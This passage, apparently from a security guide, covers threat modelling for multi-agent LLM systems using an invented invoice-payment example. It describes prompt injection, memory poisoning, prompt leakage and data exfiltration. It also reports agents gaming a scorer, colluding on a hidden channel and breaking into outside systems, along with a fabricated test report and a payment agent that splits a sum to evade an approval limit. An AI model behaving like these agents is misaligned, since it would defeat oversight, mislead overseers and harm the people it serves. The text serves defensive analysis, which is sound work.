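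OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list of the most serious risks, with advice on preventing each. Its entries are broad enough that most systems have an example of nearly all of them:

| Risk | An example in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A hidden sentence persuades Checker to approve an invoice |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Messenger emails one vendor's details to another |
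| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone uses Payer's credential for other payments |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The payment server's operator rewrites a tool description |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | None, because no agent runs code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Reader stores a false vendor note |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Another program sends a report in Reader's name |
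| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A misread account number passes through every agent |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The approver trusts a misleading payment summary |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised Payer issues payments that nobody ordered |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that complements ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics. A tactic is an attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. Each technique has a number, a description, a maturity rating and a label showing whether it concerns agents or other kinds of system.

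MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. The rating does not measure how likely a technique is to work in a particular system, such as the invoice system, where a "Realized" technique may be impossible and a "Feasible" one easy.

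A scenario that cites an ATLAS technique should also record the ATLAS version, because ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies.

Incident reports contain details that catalogues leave out, especially who the attackers were and what they wanted. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button tells the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's findings cover attempts, so they don't show how often the trick works. The attackers were businesses looking for customers, which gives the invoice company a reason to consider genuine vendors as well as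 thieves. A vendor could plant a note about itself, for instance that the company has agreed to pay it early.

Comparing several incidents can show which steps attackers depend on. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques. It then drew the sequence of steps and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A team can do the same with its own scenarios by marking the steps that recur.

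### The vendor-note scenario

A first attempt at a scenario is often a single sentence, such as "An attacker poisons the shared memory and steals money." Nobody can test this or say which change would prevent it. A template with eight fields forces the team to be specific:

| Field | The vendor-note scenario |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | A stranger who knows the name of a real vendor and can send email that appears to come from it, but has no login to the company's systems |
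| Entry point | The invoice mailbox |
| Path | Mailbox, Reader, vendor notes, Checker, Orchestrator, Payer, bank |
| Condition at each step | The six conditions listed below |
| Boundary crossed | Between the vendor notes, which carry no authority, and Checker's report, which clears an invoice for payment |
| Asset lost | $4,000 at first, then up to $10,000 for each further invoice |
| Visible traces | Two emails, the note, Checker's reasons, and a first payment to an unfamiliar account |
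| Assumption that would make the scenario fail | Checker accepts account numbers only from the vendor records |

The attack is the earlier one with the forged notice of a new bank account. It has six steps, and each works only if its condition holds:

1. The attacker emails a notice that the vendor has changed banks. The mailbox must accept the email without proof that the vendor sent it.
2. Reader writes the new account number in a vendor note. Reader must have permission to store bank details from an unverified email.
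3. The attacker sends an invoice for $4,000 with the same account number. Nobody must compare the invoice with what the company has ordered.
4. Checker sees that the number differs from the vendor records, finds the note and reports a match. It must treat the note as good enough to override the records.
5. Orchestrator tells Payer to pay. It must take the account number from the invoice and accept Checker's report without further evidence.
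6. Payer sends the money. The bank must accept a new payee, and the amount must be $10,000 or less, or a person would have to approve it.

An engineer might object that Checker would never trust a note over the vendor records. This objection concerns the assumption in the last field, which the team can test by giving a copy of Checker a false note and an invoice that matches it. If Checker reports a mismatch with the vendor records every time, this version of the attack probably fails at step 4.

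Unlike the vague version, the field for traces also shows that the real vendor has no reason to complain, because it never sent the false invoice and isn't waiting for the money. Its next genuine invoice will carry the old account number, which matches the vendor records but contradicts the note. An alert on that contradiction could reveal the fraud. Otherwise the company may discover it only when somebody asks what the $4,000 was for.

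Once the scenario is complete, the team can tag it so that others can find it. The false sender fits T9, and the note fits T1 and ASI06. Two ATLAS techniques also come close. *Memory* covers an attacker who alters what a language model remembers from one chat to the next, but it describes a database specific to one user, whereas here Reader writes the vendor notes and Checker reads them. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers material planted where an agent's tool will retrieve it, including false information as well as hidden instructions. It fits step 4 better because the note contains false information but no instruction, so a filter that looks only for commands would let it through.

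### Forwards from an entry point or backwards from a loss

The team built the vendor-note scenario forwards, starting at the mailbox, following the arrows on the map and asking at each component what an attacker could do next. This works well for finding losses that nobody had in mind. For example, a false message in the same mailbox could travel through Reader and Orchestrator to Messenger, which might then send other vendors a fraudulent request in the company's name. But many forward paths don't end in a loss, and a team can spend an afternoon following them.

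To work backwards, the team starts with a loss and asks what would have to happen immediately before it, then repeats the question. The result is an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the alternative or joint steps towards it as branches. Here is a small one for the invoice system:

- **Goal: the company pays an account that isn't the vendor's.** Either of these is enough:
  - Payer receives an order with the wrong account number. Both of these must happen:
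    - An invoice carries the attacker's account number.
    - The number passes the check, for any one of these reasons:
      - A vendor note supports it.
      - Someone has changed the vendor records.
      - A hidden sentence makes Checker report a match.
      - Orchestrator accepts a "match" although Checker has compared nothing.
  - Someone changes the account number after Payer has sent the order.

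An attacker might change the vendor records through the supplier registration form, without planting a note or deceiving any agent. A team that started from the mailbox would not have found this route. The tree also shows that if ordinary code always took the account number from the vendor records, three of the four reasons under the check would no longer lead to the goal. Changing the records would still lead there, and would become more attractive to an attacker.

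Working backwards depends on a good list of losses. If nobody thinks of fraudulent emails to vendors as a loss, no attack tree will have them at its root. A sensible team therefore works in both directions and checks whether the forward paths connect to the trees.

### Schneider's method, step by step

Schneider combines the two directions. The 2026 version of his method has eight steps in three phases. He cites EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking on anything, as an example of what a review of separate components would miss.

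The discovery phase uses Schneider's five zones, familiar from mapping the attack surface, to find the paths:

1. Assign the system's parts to the zones.
2. List the entry points in each zone.
3. Walk a realistic attack through the zones. At each point, ask what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it and what would happen if they failed. Schneider advises teams to understand the whole path before they propose any controls, since people tend to start solving the first problem they see.

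The formalisation phase gives the most serious paths a fixed structure:

4. Draw an attack tree for each high-risk scenario.
5. Tag each step in the tree with a risk from OWASP's Top 10 and a threat family from its catalogue. The tags lead to OWASP's advice on defences.
6. Use OWASP's cross-reference to AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors certify AI agents, to find requirements that may apply. If a necessary control has no matching requirement, record the attack step that justifies it, so that nobody later removes the control for being absent from the standard.

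The validation phase tries to break the result:

7. Ask what happens if someone bypasses or misconfigures each control, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts.
8. Check each session for the "lethal trifecta" that can leak private data. Then go through MAESTRO's seven layers and four features of agent systems: unpredictability, autonomy, agents' identities and communication between agents.

Schneider's worked example shows why step 7 comes after the controls. A malicious tool server steals a developer's credentials by hiding instructions in a tool description. One control records a digital fingerprint of the description when the company approves the tool and checks it at every call. But a compromised server can change what the tool does without changing the description, so the fingerprint will still match. The company therefore also needs to limit which credentials the server can reach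 and where it can send data.

Schneider finds the root of the tree harder to write than the branches. A goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" is too vague, so he writes an "evil user story", which names a persona, what it wants and why. For the invoice system, it might read, "As a false vendor, I want my note to count as proof of my bank account, so that the company pays me." The persona can also be one of the company's own agents. Schneider asks teams to consider each agent both as a rogue and as a loyal agent that an attacker has turned against its user. He thinks teams usually forget the second case, which includes Checker in the vendor-note scenario.

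The sixth step takes some judgement because the cross-reference lists relevant requirements but doesn't guarantee that they are sufficient. For poisoned memory, it lists requirements on adversarial testing, input filtering and logging, among others. Schneider notes that no requirement specifically covers labelling retrieved text with its origin. That label is one way to stop Checker from relying on a note based on an unverified email, but the company would have to justify it from its own attack tree. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and its July 2026 release narrowed several of the gaps that OWASP identified in May.

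The method comes from Schneider's consulting work, and he sells assessments based on it. He reports no comparison with teams that used another method. He cites a 2024 study by Broccia and others in which people understood attack trees that include defences and found them useful, but this doesn't show that drawing trees helps people find more attacks.

### Attack graphs generated by software

A large system has too many paths for a team to walk through in a workshop. ATAG, the tool from Gandhi and colleagues, generates them from a formal description. It takes three kinds of input:

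- Facts about the agents: who receives the user's request, who produces the final output, which tools they have, and how they connect to each other and to the internet.
- Facts about weaknesses in the language models, from a database that the researchers built. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks.
- Facts about missing safeguards, such as an agent whose input nobody filters.

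ATAG then applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language in which a rule's conclusion holds whenever all its conditions hold. Each conclusion can serve as a condition for another rule, so ATAG builds a chain from the attacker's entry point to the goal. MulVAL, the program underlying ATAG, has long done this for ordinary computer networks.

The researchers tested ATAG on two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The first is a trip planner in which three agents work in sequence, and three rules describe the attack on it:

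1. The first agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a known weakness to malicious links, and nothing filters the input.
2. The second agent can be made to exceed its task if the first is open to prompt injection, its own model has a matching weakness, and it has access to the internet.
3. The third agent can give the user false information if the second can exceed its task and its own model accepts malicious content from a web page.

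In the demonstration, the planner sent the user to a location that the attacker had chosen. The second application answers email using an orchestrator and four other agents. An attacker's first email got one of these agents to reveal its instructions in the reply. A second email got the agent that writes replies to search the mailbox for confidential messages and include extracts in its reply. The graph for this system needed six rules.

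Gandhi and colleagues found that one missing filter at the first agent could expose the whole chain of agents in the trip planner. Because those agents ran in sequence, there was a single line of attack, while the email system's hierarchy gave the attacker more than one possible goal. The researchers also report that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated. Since they wrote the rules for those same attacks, this shows that the notation can express such attacks, but not that the tool can discover new ones.

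ATAG as published could not find the vendor-note scenario. Each of its rules requires a known weakness in a model, and Checker needs no such weakness to trust a note that its designers told it to read. The description of a system can label a connection as long-term memory, but the published rules ignore the label, so they treat a note from March like a message sent a second ago. The invoice company would have to add a rule of its own, such as this one:

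```
wrongPayment :-
  outsiderCanWriteTo(reader),
  storesBankDetails(reader, vendorNotes),
  reads(checker, vendorNotes),
  acceptsAsProof(checker, vendorNotes).
```

The first line is true if the other four are. The rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of the attack. The program can then check every later version of the system for the same combination, a check people are likely to forget.

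The facts are also either true or false, so they cannot describe a safeguard that works only some of the time. If the trip planner had an input filter, the first rule would fail and the attack would disappear from the graph, even though filters still let more than 8% of direct attacks succeed in Paul and Nandy's tests. ATAG uses reported success rates to score only the paths that remain. It also cannot model an attacker who learns from failures, which Gandhi and colleagues mention only as a possible future use. They leave its performance on larger systems to later work.

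In the trip planner's scenario, the attacker adds a sentence to the user's own travel request, but Gandhi and colleagues do not explain how a stranger could do so. A graph can be logically correct even if no realistic attacker could take its first step. The template would have exposed this gap, because the field for attacker and access would be empty.

### Do catalogues narrow the search?

Some practitioners object that people who use a catalogue learn to look only for what it lists. A team that has worked through a list of seventeen threats may feel finished, even if the worst problem in its system isn't on the list. The history of ATLAS gives this objection some support. In September 2025, its fifteen tactics did not include Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one part of a system to another. MITRE added that tactic in October, although it had long been part of ATT&CK. A team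 that relied on ATLAS alone that September would have had no heading for an attack that spreads between agents.

The questions used to select threats can also cause a team to miss relevant ones. In OWASP's example of invoice fraud, listed under T15 (Human Manipulation), hidden instructions make an AI assistant replace a vendor's bank details, and a user then sends the money. A company whose agents pay every invoice automatically would answer no to the question about human involvement and skip the example closest to its business.

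Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, takes the opposite view. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is a fair reply, since people without a catalogue still have habits and blind spots. But using a catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise, and neither Schneider nor Gandhi and colleagues compare teams with and without one. Until somebody runs that comparison, a simple precaution is for the team to write its own scenarios before opening the catalogue.

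What-if variation helps a team find attacks that the catalogue doesn't list. The team changes one field of a finished scenario and works out the consequences. Suppose the company responds to the vendor-note scenario by checking that each email really comes from the vendor's address. What if the attacker has broken into the vendor's mailbox? The email passes the check, and the attack still works. Suppose the company then requires an employee to phone the vendor about any new bank account. What if the attacker first emails a new phone number, which Reader stores as another helpful note? The employee calls the attacker, who confirms the change. The phone call is a good control only if the number comes from the vendor records and nobody can change those records by email.

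Working backwards from losses is a stronger remedy because it starts with the company's own money, data and obligations instead of a published list. In the tree for the wrong payment, the changed vendor records appeared because somebody asked how a false number could pass the check. People still draw the branches from what they know, so it helps to include someone from the accounts department, who may remember how earlier frauds worked.

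The template's first field is for the attacker, so a team that insists on filling in every field would leave out cases that have none. The Replit database deletion involved no attacker, and OWASP's T7 includes harmful strategies that agents develop without any malicious input.

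## Can a threat model cover harm that no outsider starts?

Suppose the invoice company instructs Payer to pay every invoice on the day it arrives. A genuine invoice for $14,000 arrives while the human approver is on holiday. Payer sends two payments of $7,000, each below the $10,000 limit, and reports that it has paid the invoice. The vendor receives the right amount, and nobody has deceived an agent. But Payer has bypassed the approval rule, and if Reader later misreads a $1,400 invoice as $14,000, Payer could pay it the same way without a human checking it.

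A search that starts with an attacker could easily miss this case, because nobody spoofs or tampers with anything and each payment is within Payer's permissions. OWASP is inconsistent on whether such cases belong in a threat model. Its general guides count incidental events as threats, but its catalogue of agent threats describes threat modelling as analysis "from an adversarial perspective".

Software testers who check one function at a time may also miss these cases. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email all work correctly.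 The leak would count as a security failure if an attacker had caused it, and the same control could prevent it in either case.

Harm that no outsider starts can arise in more ways when a system has several agents. The Gradient Institute identified six kinds of failure in a study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025). These failures include one unreliable agent derailing a whole process, communication breakdowns that spread, and blind spots that agents share.

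### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many communicated, and a large group broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

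OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

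Early reports said the agents were trying to get the test answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for them. METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not improve their scores.

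OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause, but it too reports that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, gives a summary that fits both accounts. Greenblatt writes that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, while some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access that the group could share.

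These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the transcripts. Their data was also missing a small part of the communication. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of its motive, but it may omit some of what influenced the agent.

An ordinary threat model assumes that a component does harm only if it is defective or under hostile control. That assumption failed at OpenAI, where the agents took what the company calls "dangerous actions that no human directed". The event was an internal failure in OpenAI's threat model but an outside attack in that of Hugging Face, which faced what looked like an ordinary intruder. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who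 was responsible.

OpenAI's assumption that the agents were isolated was also wrong. The agents all used one internal service for another purpose, and text that one agent left there could reach the others. On an attack surface map, that service counts as shared memory, although nobody designed it for that.

Several conditions made matters worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. They also influenced each other. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

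OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards used in its products. It later found that the product version's instructions and surrounding software could reduce attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved that monitoring with hindsight.

An unusually persistent research model carried out most of the attack, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a payment agent would behave this way. But Payer's split payment arises from similar conditions. Payer has a target to meet, an obstacle it cannot legitimately remove, and no acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

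### Seventeen proposed classes of threat

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) described several of these patterns the year before the incident. They propose seventeen classes of threat and consider ten absent from OWASP's multi-agent guide and seven only partly covered. Three involve an outsider: one who splits a forbidden task among several agents, one who plants a hidden function in a model, and one who uses AI to help manipulate the people who maintain software. The other fourteen can arise without an outsider.

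Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call their approach anticipatory because it considers what could happen as well as what has happened. They say their scenarios draw on practical systems and research, but they don't specify which classes anyone has observed, so the last column of this table compares the main classes with evidence from other cases.

| Class | Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example | Evidence |
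|---|---|---|
| Metric overfitting | Agents include certain keywords to pass an automatic evaluation | Observed: OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer |
| Goal drift | A planning agent changes the strategy, and another agent completes the wrong task | Observed: OpenAI's agents left their own tasks for group projects |
| Delegation pressure | A planner forces a task through despite a verifier's objections | Observed in a similar form: the "GO" message came from another agent on the board |
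| Covert coordination | A planner and a verifier develop signals that a filter does not recognise | Partly observed: OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised channel |
| Emergent insider threat | Agents attack a verifier because their objectives conflict with its role | Partly observed: OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer that they believed was a model |
| Trust misuse | An agent exaggerates its success to a verifier to avoid having its work reversed | Observed towards people: Replit's coding agent produced false test results |
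| Unsafe delegation | A verifier inherits permission to carry out tasks | Observed with an attacker: the ServiceNow agents used an administrator's privileges |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent invents a function, and a verifier accepts it on trust | Researchers have measured how invented claims spread between agents |
| Emergent collusion | A verifier accepts everything to keep the success rate high | Anticipated for such agents |
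| Reasoning collapse | A planner sets vague goals, and another agent tries invalid actions | Anticipated: no case cited |

Another anticipated class is harm caused by a defence. A security filter might rephrase a request to the vendor records and drop the words "for this vendor only", so that Checker receives every vendor's bank details. The invoice company would have to count its own filters among the components that can cause harm.

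The classes overlap, as Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt partly acknowledge. An invented claim, for example, can trigger both goal drift and a collapse of reasoning. Payer's split payment could count as goal drift, or as metric overfitting, because Payer meets its target without respecting the purpose of the rule. A team can use the list to prompt discussion without deciding which label is correct. The gaps that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found apply only to the multi-agent guide, since OWASP's later catalogue includes misaligned agents and false information that spreads.

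### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The right remedy depends partly on what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses these two factors to distinguish three kinds of failure.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. The first moved right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the second moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In the invoice system, a slow confirmation from the bank could make both Orchestrator and Payer retry the same payment.

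**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resources in only 54% of cases. Conflict could arise at the invoice company if Messenger kept postponing payment to save cash and a vendor's agent responded by cancelling deliveries. Both companies would then lose business.

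**Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high, which they could have done without being told to. Reader and Checker might also collude if the company judged both by the number of invoices they cleared.

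Better communication reduces miscoordination, but it can make collusion easier. Orchestrator and Payer need a shared record of which payments are pending, but Reader and Checker should not be able to negotiate over what counts as a match. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. The Hugging Face incident fits their definition of collusion because the agents cooperated effectively when OpenAI wanted them to work alone.

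### Treating an agent as a possible insider

Companies already plan for employees who misuse a valid login. A team can do the same for agents by assuming that each one might use any of its permissions in any way, whatever its instructions. The team then asks what each agent could reach, what damage it could do and what it could hide. On the attack surface map, the team marks each agent as a possible starting point for harm, even if no outsider can write to it.

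This approach helps because nobody has to predict a motive. OpenAI's staff could have identified the shared service by asking what one agent could write that another could read, without guessing that agents would want to study a scorer.

Looking for a malicious employee can still be misleading. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to manipulate the evaluation. A monitor that looks for hostile intentions might miss an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

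Some controls on employees also work less well on agents. Companies often require two people to approve a payment, but a second agent's approval is weaker protection if both agents share a model.

### Looking for unsafe actions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for identifying actions that could lead to harm, then working out what might cause them. An attack is only one possible cause. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also lists human error, design errors, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

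Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of a missing requirement. When the spacecraft extended its legs, sensors sent signals like those of a landing. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software therefore shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed.

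A basic analysis of Payer has four steps:

1. **Identify the losses and hazards.** The company could lose money it does not owe, or a vendor could stop supplying it. The hazards that could lead to these losses are a payment without a valid debt or the required approval, and a valid invoice that remains unpaid after its due date.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Orchestrator instructs Payer, Payer instructs the bank, and the bank returns confirmations and errors.
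3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon.
4. **Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The causes may include wrong information, a missing requirement or an attacker.

Each unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of action, the instruction, the context and the hazard. For the split payment, the entry might read: "Payer provides a payment of $10,000 or less when the payments for the same invoice total more than $10,000 and nobody has approved them, which leads to a payment without the required approval." The context matters because a payment of $7,000 is usually safe.

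| Type of action | When Payer's action is unsafe | A possible cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | A valid invoice is due | The approver is away, and nobody can take over |
| Pays | Another payment has already settled the invoice | The bank's confirmation went missing, so Payer tried again |
| Pays | The payments for one invoice total more than $10,000 without approval | Payer must pay the same day, and the limit applies to each payment separately |
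| Pays too early | Checker has not finished | Orchestrator assigned the check and the payment together |

The fourth type, continuing too long or stopping too soon, doesn't apply because Payer issues single payments. It would apply if Payer managed a monthly payment that had to stop when a contract ended.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents that use tools. They ask who depends on the system and what each of them values, then derive losses, requirements and finally exact rules. For the calendar agent, "protect privacy" becomes a rule that an email must exclude information private from its recipient. Code outside the agent enforces the rules, of which there are four kinds. For Payer, they could be:

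- forbid payments to accounts that are not in the vendor records
- require a check with the bank before Payer repeats a payment
- allow payments after a match if the total for the invoice is at most $10,000
- ask a person to confirm a larger total

Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar agent's rules on a formal model, using software that examines every possible sequence of actions up to a certain length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none when they were in force. This is evidence that rules can block a leak while still letting the agent do useful work. However, the researchers had not yet built a program to enforce the rules on a real agent, and the result depends on private data being labelled correctly.

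### What each method finds in Payer

| Problem | Treating Payer as an insider | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Payer splits a large invoice | Likely to find it as a way round the limit | Likely to find it and trace it to the same-day target |
| Payer repeats a payment after a lost confirmation | Likely to miss the cause | Likely to find it |
| Payer leaves a valid invoice unpaid | May find it as sabotage, but miss the absent approver | Likely to find it |
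| Payer gives the approver a misleading summary | Likely to find it | Likely to find it when considering wrong information |
| Payer sends confidential data in the text attached to a payment | Likely to find it | May miss it if the team considers only the payment |

These are judgements about one invented system, and a skilled team might find all five problems with either method. The main difference is that the insider method leads to tighter permissions, such as a limit on the total for each invoice instead of on each payment, while STPA also leads the team to the instruction that made Payer look for a way round the payment limit. The company could then drop the same-day target, appoint a substitute approver and let Payer report that it cannot proceed.

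The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in STPA. A team using it works from a drawing of the control structure, and if the team draws the agents as isolated, it may never consider messages between them. A team that treats the agents as insiders would be more likely to find the hidden channel, because it starts from everything the agents can write to. However, the team using STPA would be more likely to notice the impossible tasks and the missing monitoring, because it asks what leads a controller to act unsafely and what information would reveal the problem.

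Evidence that STPA works better for AI than other methods is still limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) finds that STPA could identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but recommends it as a complement to existing safety practices. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two other methods to a coding agent inside an AI company and reports complementary findings. That scenario came from public documents, so the study doesn't test whether a team with access to the real system would prevent more accidents. Neither study compares STPA with treating an agent as an insider.

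The invoice company can use both methods in one threat model. It can rename the scenario template's "Attacker and access" field to "Cause and access", then enter an outsider, a misused permission or a badly chosen target as the cause. The remaining fields still work for the split payment. The path runs from Orchestrator through Payer to the bank, the asset at risk is the company's control over large payments, and the visible trace is two payments with the same invoice number.

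## How do you rank scenarios and choose defences?

The invoice company now has more scenarios than it can deal with at once, from the hidden sentence in an invoice to the large payment that Payer splits in two. Teams usually rank scenarios by risk, which combines likelihood and harm. The company can estimate harm fairly well because it knows how much Payer can send and whether the bank can recall a payment. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on the attacker, the models and the connections between the agents, and published success rates vary too much to rely on.

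### Why incident counts are a poor guide to likelihood

Records of past incidents can help estimate how likely an attack scenario is. OWASP used such records, along with practitioners' votes, to rank the risks in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software that uses language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the votes made up 75% of the ranking, and data on 6,639 real incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incident counts alone.

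OWASP explains the gap as a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. This may be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried, or if victims didn't notice or report the attacks. The databases also don't show how many attempts failed, so nobody can turn the count into a success rate. A team therefore has to use judgement, either to sort scenarios into coarse grades or to estimate rough probabilities and improve them through tests.

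### MATRA, step by step

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, take the first approach. Their method adapts a risk assessment guide from NIST, the American standards agency, and uses three grades: low, moderate and high. It starts from what the company could lose and has four stages:

1. **Analyse the system.** The team draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets that need protection, such as databases and credentials.
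2. **Rate the impact.** For each asset, the people responsible for the business judge the harm if it leaks, if it becomes wrong or if it becomes unavailable. Impact is low if recovery is quick, moderate if it takes effort and extra resources, and high if it is prolonged or impossible. The team leaves out attackers who have no credible motive or no way in.
3. **Build attack trees.** Each serious loss becomes the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Below each objective are techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and the concrete ways to use them in this system, such as a support email.
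4. **Rate the risk.** For each concrete way in, the team compares the attacker's ability with the skill required, then judges how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls. A table combines the two grades into one likelihood.

An attacker will choose the easiest way to achieve an objective, so each objective gets the grade of its most likely attack. Since every objective is necessary, the scenario gets the grade of its least likely objective. Another table turns likelihood and impact into a risk score:

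| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the invoice company rates a payment to a thief as moderate impact. The thief must get a false account number past the check and then get Payer to send money to it. With no control against either step, the team rates the likelihood of both as high, and the risk is 6. If Payer could pay only accounts that a person had registered, the likelihood of the payment might fall to low. The risk would then be 2, although the false number would pass the check as easily as before.

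The method also covers harm without an attacker if the team replaces the attacker's ability with an estimate of how often the model makes the mistake by itself.

### Sandboxing and least privilege in the OpenClaw case

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imagined developer who runs an online booking business and uses OpenClaw to query the customer database and answer support emails. They identify nine possible losses, eight of them with high impact, and examine three in detail.

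One control was to run the agent's commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach) without network access. Another was least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions it needs.

| Loss | Cause | Risk by default | Effect of the sandbox | Risk with other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks | Hidden instructions in a customer's email | 9 | Still 9 | 3, with approved email recipients and a filter on web addresses in replies |
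| The booking platform stops | Instructions on a web page trigger an enormous database query | 9 | None | 3, with limits on queries |
| Booking records become wrong | The model writes a faulty command | 6 | None | 3, with read-only access to the database |

The sandbox does not prevent the leak because the agent's email tool runs outside it. The agent can also put stolen data into the web address of an image, which the developer's messaging app fetches automatically.

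In the faulty command scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels paid ones too. Read-only access prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked, and the risk score does not include that loss of function. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative that lets the agent make changes but requires a person to confirm each one before it becomes permanent.

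All the scores in the table are judgements, since nobody attacked the agent or counted its mistakes. Van hamme and colleagues judged the impact, the attackers' ability, the skill required and the strength of each control, then derived the remaining scores from the tables. The findings about the architecture are more solid because anyone can check which tools run outside the sandbox.

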